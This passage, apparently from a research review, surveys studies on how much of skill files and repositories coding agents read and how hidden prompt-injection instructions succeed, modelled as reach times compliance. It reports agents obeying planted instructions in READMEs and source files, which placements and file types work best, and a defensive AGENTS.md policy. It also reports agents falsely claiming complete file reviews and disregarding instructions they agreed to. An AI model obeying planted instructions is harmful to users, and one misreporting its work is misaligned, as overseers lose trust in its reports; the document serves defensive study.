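| Claude Code, when the agent uses the skill | 1–900 | The harness |
| Claude Code, after compaction | 1–500, or fewer if newer skills use up the budget | The harness |
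| Codex, when the user selects the skill | 1–900 | The harness |
| Codex, when the model selects the skill | 1–220 in the example command, more if the model continues | The model |
| Antigravity, first read, according to the forum report | 1–800 | The harness |

For a file this long, the agent reads 24 to 100 per cent of the lines when it first opens the skill, depending on the harness and on how the user asks for the skill. Researchers comparing models should therefore keep both the same. If they test Claude in Claude Code and GPT in Codex, they can't tell how much of a difference in coverage comes from the models.

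### How many skills are long enough for the limits to matter

Most public SKILL.md files are much shorter than the example. In the collection that Zhang and colleagues studied, the median body is 169 lines long, so a command that prints the first 220 lines would show all of it. Only 10.4 per cent of the files exceed the recommended 500 lines. A single repository contributed 17,284 of the files, so its contributors' habits strongly affect these figures.

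Skills in the research library are longer, with a median instruction file of 2,857 tokens according to Kassis and colleagues. Claude Code would still keep at least half of these skills intact through one compaction, provided the agent had not used too many of them. The PowerPoint skill's main file is close to the recommended maximum number of lines, and an agent that read 220 lines at a time would need three calls to finish it.

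Limits on SKILL.md also matter less when most of a skill's text is in other files. In the research library, 154 skills come with reference documents, which hold about 2.5 million tokens, or 83.7 per cent of the library's documentation. An agent would normally open one of these documents only if the main file pointed to it. Other skills have too much in the main file. Zhang and colleagues recommend moving long code samples and large sets of examples out of SKILL.md, and found that 37 per cent of public skills don't follow this advice. In Claude Code, an instruction placed among those examples enters the context whenever the agent uses the skill, but if the examples were in a reference file, it would enter only when the agent opened that file.

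An agent can't always read all the reference files either. Kassis and colleagues calculated that in 29 of their 46 example workflows, loading every reference document for the skills involved would exceed a 200,000-token window. The largest would need about 466,000 tokens. That would fit in the million-token window of recent Claude models, but the user would pay for all those tokens, and the conversation would need compaction sooner.

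## How much agents read when they are left to choose

Agents often read less than the software allows. Within those limits, the model usually decides whether to load a skill, which of its files to open, and how far to read in each. Researchers have studied these decisions separately, with different models and tasks, so their results can't be combined into a single figure for how much of a skill agents read.

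### Agents often ignore skills that would help

Liu, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *How Well Do Agentic Skills Work in the Wild*, tested three models on 84 tasks from SkillsBench, a benchmark that supplies skills written for each task. These skills reveal much of the solution. For a task that involves finding the days when water stations recorded flooding, one skill explains how to download the water levels, another gives the address of the flood thresholds, and a third contains code for counting the days. The researchers put the skills in the agent's environment and let it decide whether to load them. Claude Opus 4.6, running in Claude Code, loaded at least one skill in 62 per cent of runs and all of the task's skills in 49 per cent.

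The agent probably completed fewer tasks because it ignored skills. It completed 51.2 per cent of the tasks when it chose for itself, 55.4 per cent when the researchers told it to load every skill, and 35.4 per cent without any skills.

In two harder settings, the agent searched a collection of about 34,000 public skills and retrieved the five best matches. The skills written for the task were in the collection in one setting but not in the other. The table shows the share of runs in which each model loaded at least one skill.

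| Skills available to the agent | Claude Opus 4.6 | Kimi K2.5 | Qwen3.5-397B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Those written for the task | 62.2% | 86.1% | 73.8% |
| Five search results, from a collection that includes those skills | 44.4% | 69.7% | 65.5% |
| Five search results, from a collection without them | 16.3% | 37.7% | 54.8% |

A low loading rate can reflect good judgement. In the last setting, the skills fitted the tasks poorly, and Kimi and Qwen did slightly worse with them than without them. Claude loaded them least often and did slightly better than it had without skills.

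But loading a skill more often doesn't always help. Liu and colleagues also had the agent try each task first and then rewrite the skills it had found to suit that task. In the hardest setting, Claude then loaded a skill in 61 per cent of runs, up from 16 per cent, but completed no more tasks. An agent chooses a skill before reading its body, so the new names and descriptions probably explain most of the increase. Any hidden instruction in the body would also enter the context more often.

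Newer models vary even more in how often they load skills. *Demystifying Agent Skills for Smart Contract Auditing* (Gao, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) tested agents with 83 skills installed for finding security flaws in smart contracts, programs that run on a blockchain and often control money. Each agent was given 40 audits and wasn't told to use the skills. GPT-5.5 in Codex loaded skills in all 40 audits, usually several per audit. Gemini 3.5 Flash in Antigravity loaded them in 13, GLM-5.1 in OpenCode in 3, and Claude Opus 4.8 in Claude Code in none.

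Claude Opus 4.8 found 64 of the 120 known flaws when the skills were available and 62 when they weren't. It opened none of the skills, so the difference is probably due to chance. A better result after someone installs a skill is therefore weak evidence that the agent read it.

Gao and colleagues conclude that loading depends mainly on the model. They ran a weaker model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, in three harnesses, and it loaded a skill in at most one of 40 audits. But a test on a model that almost never loads skills can't show whether the harness matters for a model that sometimes does. Claude Code's limit on the list of skills may also have contributed to Claude's result. At roughly 100 tokens each, the entries for 83 skills would take up about 8,300 tokens, which exceeds the limit for a 200,000-token window but not for a million-token one. Liu and colleagues attribute Kimi's high loading rate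 to its harness.

Lee, Lulla and colleagues (2026), in *Skill Roulette*, planned a study that could help settle this question, with 20,400 trials of two models, each running in the same four harnesses. They also calculate that if a job needs four skills, and an agent loads each with a probability of 0.6 independently of the others, it will load all four only 13 per cent of the time.

*mimeo* (2026), which turns the public work of well-known AI researchers into skills, also reports a low rate in a smaller test. An agent loaded the installed skill in 5 of 16 runs, but this is a rough estimate, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 14 to 56 per cent.

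### A split skill leads agents to more files

The layout of a skill's folder affects how many files an agent opens after loading the skill. *SkillJuror* (Chen, Guo and colleagues, 2026) compared two versions of the same skills. The flat version puts the instructions in one self-contained file, while the split version has a short SKILL.md that points to supporting files. A model wrote both versions, and the researchers checked that the commands, numerical thresholds and other requirements stayed the same. GPT-5.4, running in Codex, then attempted each of 82 tasks five times with each version.

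The agent accessed an average of 1.18 distinct resources per run in the flat version and 3.85 in the split one. It also kept returning to the skill later in the run with the split version, where 15.5 per cent of the steps involving the skill came in the last third, compared with 8.5 per cent in the flat version. A language model that reviewed the transcripts judged that the agent had made use of 85 per cent of its visits to resources in the split version and 76 per cent in the flat one, so the extra visits were not just browsing.

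Part of the increase follows from the design, because an agent can't open four files in a skill that has only one. Resources also include scripts, which an agent can run without reading. Still, the agent could have stopped after the short main file, but it often went on to the files mentioned there. This makes it less safe to assume that supporting files stay unread, at least for this model and these tasks.

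An agent that opens more files may not read more lines. Suppose an author splits the 900-line example into a 100-line SKILL.md and eight supporting files of 100 lines each. An agent that opens the main file and three others reads 400 lines, or 44 per cent. With the original file, an agent in Codex would have read 24 per cent if it stopped after 220 lines, or all of it if it continued to the end. Splitting the file could therefore raise or lower read coverage, and the number of resources touched doesn't show which.

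It is also unclear whether the additional files helped. The agent passed 46.1 per cent of its attempts with the split version and 42.0 per cent with the flat one. The difference of 4.1 percentage points is within the margin of error of 6.0 points, so it could be due to chance. The agent did better with the split version on 23 tasks, worse on 15 and equally well on the other 44.

### Agents leave files unread even when everything fits

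OverclaimBench comes closest to measuring how many lines agents read, although it tests file review rather than skill use. Smyth and colleagues ran twelve models 20 times on each of five tasks. Gemini 3.1 Pro refused the three tasks that involved reviewing code, which left 1,140 runs. Each task gave the agent 100 to 519 files and asked for a one-page brief based on them, such as a decision on whether a payments service was ready for release. The prompt also asked the agent to explain the scope of its review.

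The collections were small enough for the eight proprietary models to read in full. They ranged from about 17,000 tokens to about 381,000, which is 76 per cent of the smallest context window among those models. For the four open-weight models, Smyth and colleagues couldn't rule out that context limits had some effect.

Agents left at least one file untouched in 774 runs, or 67.9 per cent, even though a single line was enough for a file to count as touched. Claude Fable 5 did best, touching every file in 47 per cent of its runs. Grok-4.6 and GPT-5.6-terra did so in 18 per cent of theirs, and Gemini 3.1 Pro in none of its 40.

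Coverage was lower still when measured in lines. In 19.3 per cent of runs, agents read every line that the program could match to a single file. Even when they touched every file, they left some of these lines unread in about two runs out of five, and in 17.8 per cent of such runs they read less than half. Coverage also varied widely between runs. In one run, Claude Sonnet 5 opened one proof out of 240, and in another, Claude Fable 5 and its seven subagents read every line of 519 backlog documents.

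Smyth and colleagues then ran six of the models another 1,200 times to test the effect of subagents. In half of these runs, they told the agent to give subagents substantial parts of the work. In the other half, they prohibited subagents and told the agent to do all the work itself. The table gives the average share of lines read, including lines read by subagents, and the share of planted defects the agent reported.

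| Model | Lines read, alone | Lines read, with subagents | Defects reported, alone | Defects reported, with subagents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 57.6% | 82.6% | 27.7% | 53.7% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 87.3% | 98.9% | 69.7% | 95.7% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 67.3% | 97.6% | 54.7% | 75.7% |
| GPT-5.6-luna | 67.6% | 86.8% | 44.7% | 58.7% |
| GPT-5.6-terra | 56.4% | 72.2% | 41.3% | 51.3% |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 65.7% | 86.0% | 61.7% | 82.7% |
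| All six | 67.0% | 87.3% | 49.9% | 69.6% |

Every model read more and reported more defects when it had to use subagents. The same models could therefore read much more than they did alone. Coverage may have risen because dividing up the files left each agent less to read.

The wording of the request may also matter. Claude Opus 5 and the three GPT models never used subagents in the original runs, so for them the main difference in the "alone" runs was the added instruction to do all of the work themselves. These four models touched every file in 30 per cent of the original runs and 47 per cent of the "alone" runs. For Claude Opus 5, the figure rose from 39 to 72 per cent. The models may have taken the word "all" as a request for thoroughness, though the experiment wasn't designed to test this. The table's figures for agents working alone may therefore be higher than they would be without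 the instruction.

These percentages don't carry over directly to skills. Smyth and colleagues made the collections large and spread the evidence for defects across files, partly because simpler collections didn't reliably lead to incomplete reviews. They also developed the tasks mainly by testing them on Claude Opus, which may have biased the comparison between models. The smallest collection has 2,253 lines, while the median SKILL.md body has 169. An agent is more likely to finish a short document. But someone who asks for a review wants the agent to look through the files, while a skill's format encourages it to open only what the task needs. An agent could therefore read more of a typical SKILL.md than of these collections, but less of the skill's supporting files.

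### Agents' own accounts of what they read

In OverclaimBench, agents that missed files usually gave unreliable accounts of how much they had read. Of the 774 runs that missed at least one file, the agent falsely claimed a complete review in 409 and failed to disclose the gap in another 213. Smyth and colleagues call both kinds of report misleading, and together they make up 80.4 per cent of the incomplete runs. In the other 152 runs, the agent admitted that its review was incomplete.

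| Model | Runs that touched every file | Incomplete runs with a misleading report |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 25% | 83% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 39% | 59% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 47% | 75% |
| Grok-4.6 | 18% | 76% |
| GPT-5.6-luna | 22% | 96% |
| GPT-5.6-terra | 18% | 90% |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 41% | 95% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0% | 85% |
| GLM-5.3 | 40% | 65% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 40% | 67% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 33% | 85% |
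| Qwen3.8-27B | 43% | 82% |

In an extreme case, Claude Sonnet 5 told the user that it had read all 240 proofs in full after opening only one. Gemini 3.1 Pro was vaguer, writing that it had "evaluated" 210 issue packets when it had seen text from only 24 of the 519 files in them. Agents can also report their reading accurately. In another run on the proofs, Claude Opus 5 said it had read 74 of them line by line, listed how many came from each folder, and described 113 unread proofs as the main gap in its review.

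A language model judged whether each report was misleading. Smyth and colleagues had it judge each incomplete run eight times, and all eight verdicts agreed for 91 per cent of the runs. Most disagreements were about whether a report had made a false claim or only failed to mention the gap, so they barely affect the 80.4 per cent figure.

Agents that had read less than a tenth of the lines claimed a complete review about as often as agents that had read nearly all of them. A false claim of a complete review therefore doesn't indicate whether the agent missed a few files or almost everything.

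Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed 58.2 per cent of the planted defects, compared with 32.4 per cent for agents that touched every file. Unread files probably explain most of this difference. Agents that admitted an incomplete review missed even more, 76.8 per cent, partly because many of them were reviewing the proofs, where the defects were harder to spot. By admitting it, they at least warned the user not to rely on the review.

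Using subagents reduced the number of misleading reports from about 276 to 183 out of 600, because more reviews touched every file. But among the reviews still incomplete, the misleading share rose from 80.7 to 93.8 per cent. This may be because the main agent receives its subagents' findings without seeing which files they skipped.

In *The Compliance Gap*, Shin (2026) found a similar mismatch in older models, including Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4o. In his benchmark, BS-Bench, he asks an agent to open files one at a time but also gives it a tool that handles them in a batch. In 60 sessions with 50 files and the plainest version of the request, none of the six models opened the files one at a time, although they had agreed to do so in at least 90 per cent of sessions.

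That result depended heavily on the wording and the tools. When the request mentioned a deadline the next day, three of the models complied fully. An explicit ban on batch reading worked for some models, but GPT-4o's compliance stayed at zero. In a separate experiment, removing the batch tool raised average compliance from 0 to about 75 per cent. Shin argues that the mismatch is inevitable when training rewards only what a model writes, but these results suggest that it is easy to change in practice. BS-Bench also measures how agents read rather than how much, since an agent that used the batch tool may still have read every file.

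Shin also tested whether nine people could detect the mismatch from the agents' answers without seeing the tool calls. The agent had followed the instruction in 15 of the sessions, and the majority of the raters didn't identify any of them correctly. Language models given the same answers classified 40 to 53 per cent of the sessions correctly on average. A program that checked the tool calls was right at least 95 per cent of the time on a simpler yes-or-no version of the question. Measuring read coverage therefore requires the transcript, because neither the agent's account nor a reader's impression of it is reliable enough.

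### No line counts for SKILL.md

No published study appears to measure how many lines of SKILL.md agents read. Kassis and colleagues state that an agent always reads this file once it selects a skill, but they are describing the format, not reporting a measurement. Their claim also conflicts with the instruction in Codex's prompt to read only enough to follow the workflow.

Research on other kinds of documentation has tended to count how often agents consult it. *From Agent Behaviour to Agent-Friendly Documentation* (2026) examines how coding agents find and use the documentation in code repositories. It records 1,615 events in which agents looked for, searched or read documentation, less than 2 per cent of all events in the same sessions. The study classifies each event by the type of document, the type of interaction, what triggered it and how it turned out. These categories do not show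 how much of a document the agent read.

Claude Code inserts the whole body of a skill when it loads it, so loading rates give a rough estimate of how much of the bodies the model receives. In the easiest setting that Liu and colleagues tested, Claude Opus 4.6 loaded all of the task's skills in 49 per cent of runs and only some of them in another 13 per cent. If Claude Code already inserted whole bodies at the time of those tests, the model received on average between 49 and 62 per cent of the skills' bodies.

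The same calculation doesn't work for Codex, where the model chooses which files to open and can stop partway through one. Gao and colleagues counted a skill as loaded only if the agent explicitly read its full content, for example by opening SKILL.md, but this measure doesn't count the lines returned. The median skill was 120 lines long, so a command that printed the first 220 lines would have shown at least half of the skills in full. How much the agent read is less certain for long skills in Codex and for supporting files in any harness.

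## Why exposure is the product of reading and obeying

A written instruction can only do harm if the agent reads it and then carries it out. The attack success rate, meaning the share of all runs in which both happen, is therefore a product:

attack success rate = reach (R) × compliance (C)

Reach is the share of runs in which the agent reads the hidden instruction. Compliance is the share of those runs in which it then obeys it. If an agent reads the instruction in 80 runs out of 100 and obeys it in 20 of those 80, reach is 80 per cent, compliance is 25 per cent, and the attack success rate is 20 per cent.

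Another agent might read the instruction in only 20 runs but obey it every time. Its attack success rate is also 20 per cent, but if the next task leads both agents to read the instruction in every run, the first agent's rate rises to 25 per cent and the second's to 100 per cent.

In the coding tests by Guo and colleagues, Gemini 3.1 Pro resembled the second agent. It seldom opened documentation files, so an instruction there could rarely succeed. Its compliance was high when it did read one, but this happened in too few runs to give a reliable rate.

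The formula also assumes that the agent takes the harmful action only if it has read the instruction, which is nearly true unless the agent might take that action by mistake.

### From coverage to reach

For an instruction that fits on one line, reach is simply the coverage profile's value at that line, meaning the share of runs in which the agent reads it. If the document has *n* lines, and the profile's value at line *i* is *p*ᵢ, then an instruction on a line chosen at random has an expected reach of

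(*p*₁ + *p*₂ + … + *p*ₙ) ÷ *n*

This is the average of the profile, which equals mean read coverage. Both are the number of cases in which a run included a given line, divided by the number of runs times the number of lines.

Someone who plants an instruction can choose which line to put it on. Suppose an agent always reads only lines 1 to 200 of a 400-line file. Its coverage is 50 per cent, but reach is 100 per cent for an instruction on line 150 and 0 per cent for one on line 250. Mean coverage is therefore a poor guide to exposure when the instruction's author knows, or can guess, where agents tend to read.

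Some real tools produce a similar profile. *Exploration Structure in LLM Agents for Multi-File Change Localization* (2026), a study of how agents find the code they need to change, describes a reading tool that returns files of up to 300 lines in full, unless they are unusually dense. For a longer file, it returns the first 50 lines, the total length, and an instruction to request other parts or search within the file. If a 300-line file grows by one line, the coverage from the first read drops from 100 to about 17 per cent. This doesn't change the reach of an instruction on line 20, but the reach of one on line 250 now depends on whether the model reads further.

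Reach is harder to work out for an instruction that makes sense only if the agent reads two separate lines. It can't exceed the lower of the profile's values at those lines, but it can be much lower. If half of the runs include only line 100 and the other half include only line 300, the profile is 50 per cent at both lines, but no run includes the whole instruction.

Compliance may also differ from line to line, so multiplying two averages can give the wrong answer. Suppose an agent reads the first half of a 400-line file in every run and the second half in 20 per cent of runs. It obeys 10 per cent of the instructions it reads in the first half and 40 per cent of those it reads in the second. An instruction then succeeds in 10 per cent of runs if it is in the first half and 8 per cent if it is in the second, or 9 per cent on average. Multiplying mean coverage (60 per cent) by the simple average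 of the two compliance rates (25 per cent) gives 15 per cent, which is too high because the agent seldom reads the lines where it is most likely to obey. For the same reason, researchers can't take coverage from one study and compliance from another and expect the product to be accurate.

### Reading an instruction without obeying it

An agent that reads an instruction but doesn't carry it out may have recognised the danger, or it may have ignored the instruction without comment. Guo and colleagues tested agents with simulated email, banking and travel tools. When an instruction reached the agent but failed, GPT-4o ignored it in 81.3 per cent of cases and explicitly refused it in 0.7 per cent, while GPT-5.4 ignored it in 66.8 per cent and refused it in 33.2 per cent. An agent that silently ignores an instruction protects the user on that run but doesn't warn them that the file contains something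 suspicious.

In the remaining 18 per cent of GPT-4o's failures, the agent tried to carry out the instruction but failed. Across these tests, the instruction succeeded in 43.6 per cent of the runs in which GPT-4o read it. Counting the failed attempts as obedience raises the figure to about 54 per cent. A compliance rate based on completed actions can thus understate how often an agent tries to obey, and a more capable model that tried equally often would do more damage.

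*Security Assessment of DeepSeek Harness with A.I.G* (2026) also separates exposure from obedience. Of 14,560 runs, 5.6 per cent ended in a fully successful attack and 2.0 per cent in partial compliance. In another 21.6 per cent, the planted content reached the model, but the agent's behaviour met the criteria for neither outcome. The agent explicitly refused in 68.4 per cent of runs, much more often than in the tests of GPT-4o and GPT-5.4.

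The assessment judged every run by two methods. The rates of full success were nearly the same, at 5.6 and 5.3 per cent, but the rate of partial compliance was 2.0 per cent under the first method and 7.3 per cent under the second. Compliance figures from different studies are therefore hard to compare unless they use the same standard for how much of an instruction the agent must carry out.

### An experiment with 100 repositories

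The most direct measurements of reach and compliance in files that an agent explores for itself come from *Workspace Topology as an Attack Vector in Agentic Coding Assistants* (Day, Yadlapalli and colleagues, August 2026). The twelve researchers, from the bank Capital One, tested how the layout of a code repository affects whether an agent reads and obeys a hidden instruction. The experiment did not involve skills. In most of the tests, the instruction was in the README, the file that introduces a repository.

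The researchers selected 100 open-source repositories in ten programming languages, each between 1 and 5 megabytes so that an agent could explore one in a single session. They ran gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model that OpenAI released in 2025, in the opencode harness, which let it run commands without asking for approval. In each session, the user asked what the code did and how it was organised. The hidden instruction told the agent to run a harmless script that the researchers had added. A session counted as a success only if the agent ran the script and the output contained two markers that the script was written to print, regardless of what the agent said it had done.

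Day and colleagues counted the instruction as reached if the agent used the harness's reading tool to open the file containing it. This is less strict than the definition of reach used above, since an agent can open a file without reading every line. The difference hardly matters in the first experiment, because the instruction was at the beginning of the README, where the tool starts reading by default.

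That experiment compared repositories with simple and complex structures. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored each repository's modularity from 1 to 10, using criteria such as how the code is divided into files and how much those files depend on one another. A low score means most of the logic is in one or two files, and a high score means a reader has to piece the program together from many parts. The table gives the results of 1,261 sessions.

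| Modularity score | Sessions | Reach | Compliance | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–2 | 373 | 92.1% | 47.6% | 44.0% |
| 3–4 | 450 | 90.1% | 38.0% | 34.4% |
| 5–7 | 438 | 86.0% | 30.6% | 26.5% |

Most of the difference between the groups comes from compliance. If reach had fallen from 92.1 to 86.0 per cent while compliance stayed at 47.6 per cent, the attack success rate would have fallen only from 44 to about 41 per cent. The remaining drop of about 14 percentage points occurred because agents in complex repositories obeyed less often after opening the same kind of file. Someone who saw only the success rates might have concluded that these agents were less likely to find the instruction.

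Reach was below 100 per cent even when the user had asked for an explanation of the code and the README was in the top folder. The agent didn't open the README with the reading tool in 8 to 14 per cent of these sessions. Some of these agents may have printed the file with a shell command, which the measure doesn't count.

The reason compliance fell is less clear. Day and colleagues suggest that agents treat instructions inside small, well-defined modules as code, and they recommend modular design as a defence. But the experiment always put the instruction in the README. The part of the score closest to their explanation, how well a repository divided its code into files, did not significantly predict success. The best predictor was how far a program's behaviour depended on configuration files. The decline also wasn't steady. Compliance was 41 per cent for repositories that scored 1 but averaged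 47.6 per cent across the lowest group, so it must have been higher for those that scored 2.

Other differences between repositories, such as programming language, could also explain the result. The attack success rate ranged from 22 per cent for Java to 50 per cent for Ruby, and Java projects tend to have deep, elaborate folder structures. The confidence intervals for the simplest group (39.0 to 49.0 per cent) and the most complex group (22.6 to 30.8 per cent) don't overlap. However, these intervals treat every session as independent, and each repository was used for about a dozen sessions. The true uncertainty is larger, because a few unusual repositories could shift a whole group.

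The modularity scores are a smaller concern. When gpt-oss-120b scored the same repositories, its scores averaged about 1.3 points higher but ranked them in a similar order (correlation 0.80). The boundaries between the three groups are therefore somewhat arbitrary, but the contrast between simple and complex repositories probably isn't.

### Instructions in deeper folders

Day and colleagues ran the remaining tests on ten of the repositories, one for each language. In one test, they put the instruction on the first line of a source file, and this time reach changed a great deal as they varied how many folders deep the file was.

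The attack success rate was 38 per cent at depth 2, 24 per cent at depth 3 and 8.5 per cent at depth 4. Reach peaked at 86 per cent at depth 2, where these projects usually keep their main code. Compliance was around 40 per cent at depths 1 to 3, so the success rate at depth 3 implies a reach of about 60 per cent. Compliance also fell at depth 4, so reach there must have been higher than the 21 per cent or so that 40 per cent compliance would imply.

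The comparison is weaker than it looks because not every repository has folders at every depth. According to the researchers' list, all ten have folders at depth 2, but only seven have them at depth 3 and four at depth 4. Those four are written in Go, Java, Ruby and C. The change in repositories could therefore partly explain the drop at depth 4, and it might also explain why compliance fell there.

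How deeply a file is nested may matter less in a skill than in a repository. An agent exploring a repository has to find a deep file itself, but SKILL.md can include a supporting file's exact path and an instruction to open it. The agent may then be more likely to read a file three folders down than one in the top folder that no instruction mentions.

### A policy that the agent always reads

Reach is 100 per cent for a file the harness loads automatically. In opencode, one such file is AGENTS.md, which holds standing instructions for any agent working in a repository. Day and colleagues used it to test whether one piece of text could stop the agent from obeying another. They added a policy to AGENTS.md telling the agent not to execute scripts, commands or setup helpers it found in the repository's files. The hidden instruction stayed in the README.

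With the policy, the attack success rate fell from 25.7 per cent to 10.2 per cent, with 1,000 sessions in each condition. In 17 per cent of the sessions with the policy, the agent cited it in its reasoning before declining to run the script. This is close to the 15.5-percentage-point fall in the success rate, so the policy probably worked mainly by lowering compliance, although the researchers report only the overall success rates for this test.

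The policy prohibited almost the exact action in the hidden instruction, so the result is close to a best case for this kind of policy. The same policy might have done little against an instruction to change a file or put false information in the summary. The agent still ran the script in about one session in ten, with the prohibition in its context from the start.

A less explicit warning had no clear effect. In another 1,000 sessions, the researchers gave each repository's main folder a name that referred to prompt injection testing. The success rate fell by 3 percentage points, which could be due to chance. The agent mentioned prompt injection in 2.2 per cent of these sessions, but it took the folder's name to describe the project's purpose.

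### A file can be open and the instruction unread

Day and colleagues also moved the instruction within the README, placing it in the first 15 per cent of the file, around the middle, or in the last 15 per cent. Reach was about 75 to 86 per cent at every position. Compliance with the plain instruction fell from 8 per cent near the start to 4 per cent in the middle and 2 per cent near the end. When they presented the instruction in another format, the trend reversed, and compliance was highest near the end, at 20 per cent.

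The researchers explain the decline for the plain instruction in terms of obedience. By the time the agent gets to an instruction near the end, they argue, it has read enough to regard the file as a description of the project. But their measure of reach can't separate this explanation from a simpler one, that the agent often stopped before the end. If an agent opens the README, reads the first half and stops, the session counts as reached, and an instruction near the end counts as read but disobeyed. Measured compliance is therefore itself a product:

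measured compliance = share of opened files in which the agent read the instruction × true compliance

Agents should read an instruction near the start close to 100 per cent of the time, so true compliance there was about 8 per cent. Suppose true compliance was also 8 per cent near the end, but agents read that far in only a quarter of the READMEs they opened. Measured compliance would then be 2 per cent, the reported figure, even though agents were equally likely to obey the instructions they read in both places.

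Agents can't obey an instruction they haven't read, so the 20 per cent compliance near the end in the other format means that they read that far in at least a fifth of the files they opened. If they read equally far in both formats, agents that reached the plain instruction near the end obeyed it between 2 and 10 per cent of the time. That range includes the 8 per cent measured near the start, so the reported figures are consistent with either a fourfold drop in obedience or no drop.

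However, unread endings can't explain the reversed trend in the other format, where compliance rose toward the end. They would make compliance near the end look lower than it was, so the true increase was at least as large as the measured one.

Day and colleagues say that agents generally see both the top and the tail of a long file because the harness delivers it in pages. They give no data for this, and the fact that an agent opened a file doesn't show that it saw both ends. They also put opencode's default read window at 200 lines, so an agent that made only one read call would miss the end of any longer README.

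Other sources give a much larger window. *AT-AT* (Ravichandran, Tripathi and colleagues, 2026), a Netflix study on improving the tools that agents use, reproduces parts of the original description of OpenCode's reading tool, according to which the tool returns up to 2,000 lines from the start of a file by default. OpenCode's tool documentation gives the same number. The study's revised description also mentions a limit of about 50 kilobytes per read, which is still several hundred lines of ordinary text.

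If the default window was 2,000 lines in the version that the Capital One researchers used, a single call would have returned nearly any README in full. Most agents that opened the file would then have received the end of it, and the fall from 8 to 2 per cent would mostly reflect a real difference in obedience. This seems the likelier explanation, but it isn't certain, because an agent can request fewer lines than the default. Searching the tool's results in the transcripts for the instruction could settle the matter. Guo and colleagues did this in their own experiments, so in their results an unread passage lowers reach instead of compliance.

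### Unexplained low compliance

Compliance in the position test was also much lower than in the other tests, even near the start of the file. When the instruction was in the README and there was no policy, the attack success rate across the ten repositories was 25.7 per cent, and compliance can't be lower than the attack success rate. In the position test, which used the same model and repositories, compliance was at most 8 per cent.

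The cause is unlikely to be that agents didn't read the instruction, since the first 15 per cent of a 200-line README is only 30 lines. One known difference is that the earlier test put the instruction on the first line, while the position test could put it anywhere in the opening part of the file. An agent that has read a title and a paragraph about the project may treat what follows as description. If so, position matters most within the first few lines, and comparing the start, middle and end of the file misses most of its effect.

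The wording or format of the instruction may also have differed between the tests, since the paper's descriptions aren't entirely clear. Day and colleagues don't comment on the discrepancy. Until someone explains it, the trend within the position test is more informative than its absolute rates, and neither the 8 per cent nor the 2 per cent is a good estimate of how often an agent obeys an instruction it has read.

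### How much depends on the model

The Capital One results all come from one model in one harness, with one requested action. That model is more than a year old, and much stronger ones are now available. Newer models differ from each other in compliance far more than the simple and complex repositories did. The table shows how often, according to Guo and colleagues, seven models carried out a fixed set of harmful instructions they had read during coding and office work.

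| Model | Compliance, coding | Compliance, office work |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.0% | 2.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.0% | 1.6% |
| GPT-5.6 | 0.6% | 0.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 12.2% | 3.8% |
| Grok-4.6 | 14.4% | 6.6% |
| GPT-5-mini | 19.0% | 21.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 67.0% | 65.3% |

These rates average over actions of very different severity. GPT-5.4 followed 86 per cent of README instructions to list the files in the workspace, but none to delete a system file. The Capital One instruction to run what looked like a setup script was closer to the file-listing request, so its compliance rates may be higher than those for an openly destructive request. They may also be lower than those for the same request in a skill, since a skill is meant to direct the agent's actions and not just describe a project, as a README does.

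A model with a rate near zero on some instructions may still obey others. In another test, three standard ways of wording an instruction never succeeded against GPT-5.4, but instructions written by a model trained for the purpose succeeded in 10 of 30 cases. The agent read the instruction every time, so only its compliance differed.

How much read coverage matters depends on compliance, C. Doubling reach from 50 to 100 per cent raises the attack success rate from 0.3 to 0.6 per cent if compliance is 0.6 per cent, and from about 34 to 67 per cent if compliance is 67 per cent. This assumes that compliance stays the same when the agent reads more, but the additional text could make the agent more or less likely to obey.

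## How position, length and type of file change the risk

An agent that stops reading partway through a file misses a hidden instruction near the end, which protects the user on that run. Position could still matter after the agent has read the instruction, because the model may give more weight to some parts of its context than to others. To test this, researchers have to count only the runs in which the agent read the instruction. Guo and colleagues at Microsoft Research, the University of Chicago and several other universities did so in October 2026 for 36 kinds of place where an outsider's text can reach an agent.

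### The same wording in 36 places

Guo and colleagues built three testbeds with ten tasks each. A coding task combines two to five programming jobs in one project. In an office task, the agent works across GitHub (code reviews), Slack (team messages), Confluence (a wiki) and Jira (an issue tracker). In a tool-use task, the agent completes six to eight errands with simulated email, chat, banking and travel tools.

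The researchers call each kind of place where they planted a request a surface, such as a source file, a calendar entry or a restaurant review. They planted each of 24 harmful requests at the start, in the middle or at the end of a surface's ordinary content. They kept the wording of each request the same, so a difference in results should come from where it was put. A program then checked whether the harmful action had happened.

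The table shows compliance by position.

| Testbed | Model | Start | Middle | End |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | GPT-5.4 | 12.6% | 11.1% | 13.0% |
| Office work | GPT-5.4 | 2.3% | 3.3% | 5.7% |
| Tool use | GPT-4o | 39.5% | 40.1% | 51.2% |

An instruction at the end was at least as likely to succeed as one at the start in every testbed. Guo and colleagues conclude that the end is consistently the most effective position and suggest that text there has more influence because it is closer to the agent's next action.

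That conclusion is too strong for the coding tasks, where agents followed instructions at the end only 0.4 percentage points more often than those at the start. In the office tasks, the rate was more than twice as high at the end, but both rates were very low. The only large gap, 11.7 points, was for GPT-4o, a model from 2024. GPT-5.4 followed just 0.3 per cent of the instructions in the tool-use tasks, too few to show whether position affected it. The results are therefore good evidence that a late position doesn't make an instruction safe once the agent has read it, but weaker evidence that a late position makes it more dangerous for current models.

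### Documentation and code

The type of file made a bigger difference than the position. GPT-5.4 obeyed instructions in a project's README or TODO file 2.6 times as often as the same instructions in code or data files. Guo and colleagues call this the trust region effect, meaning that an agent behaves as if it trusted some regions of its environment more than others. The name describes behaviour, and they acknowledge that they didn't examine what happens inside the model.

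The size of the effect depended heavily on the request, as the compliance rates for GPT-5.4 show.

| Requested action | README | TODO | Code file | Data file |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| List the project's files | 86% | 61% | 19% | 30% |
| Add an insecure database query | 79% | 59% | 11% | 28% |
| Copy the system's account file | 17% | 0% | 2% | 5% |
| Write a biased selection function | 0% | 4% | 10% | 5% |
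| Add a destructive command shortcut | 0% | 0% | 2% | 2% |
| Delete a system file | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
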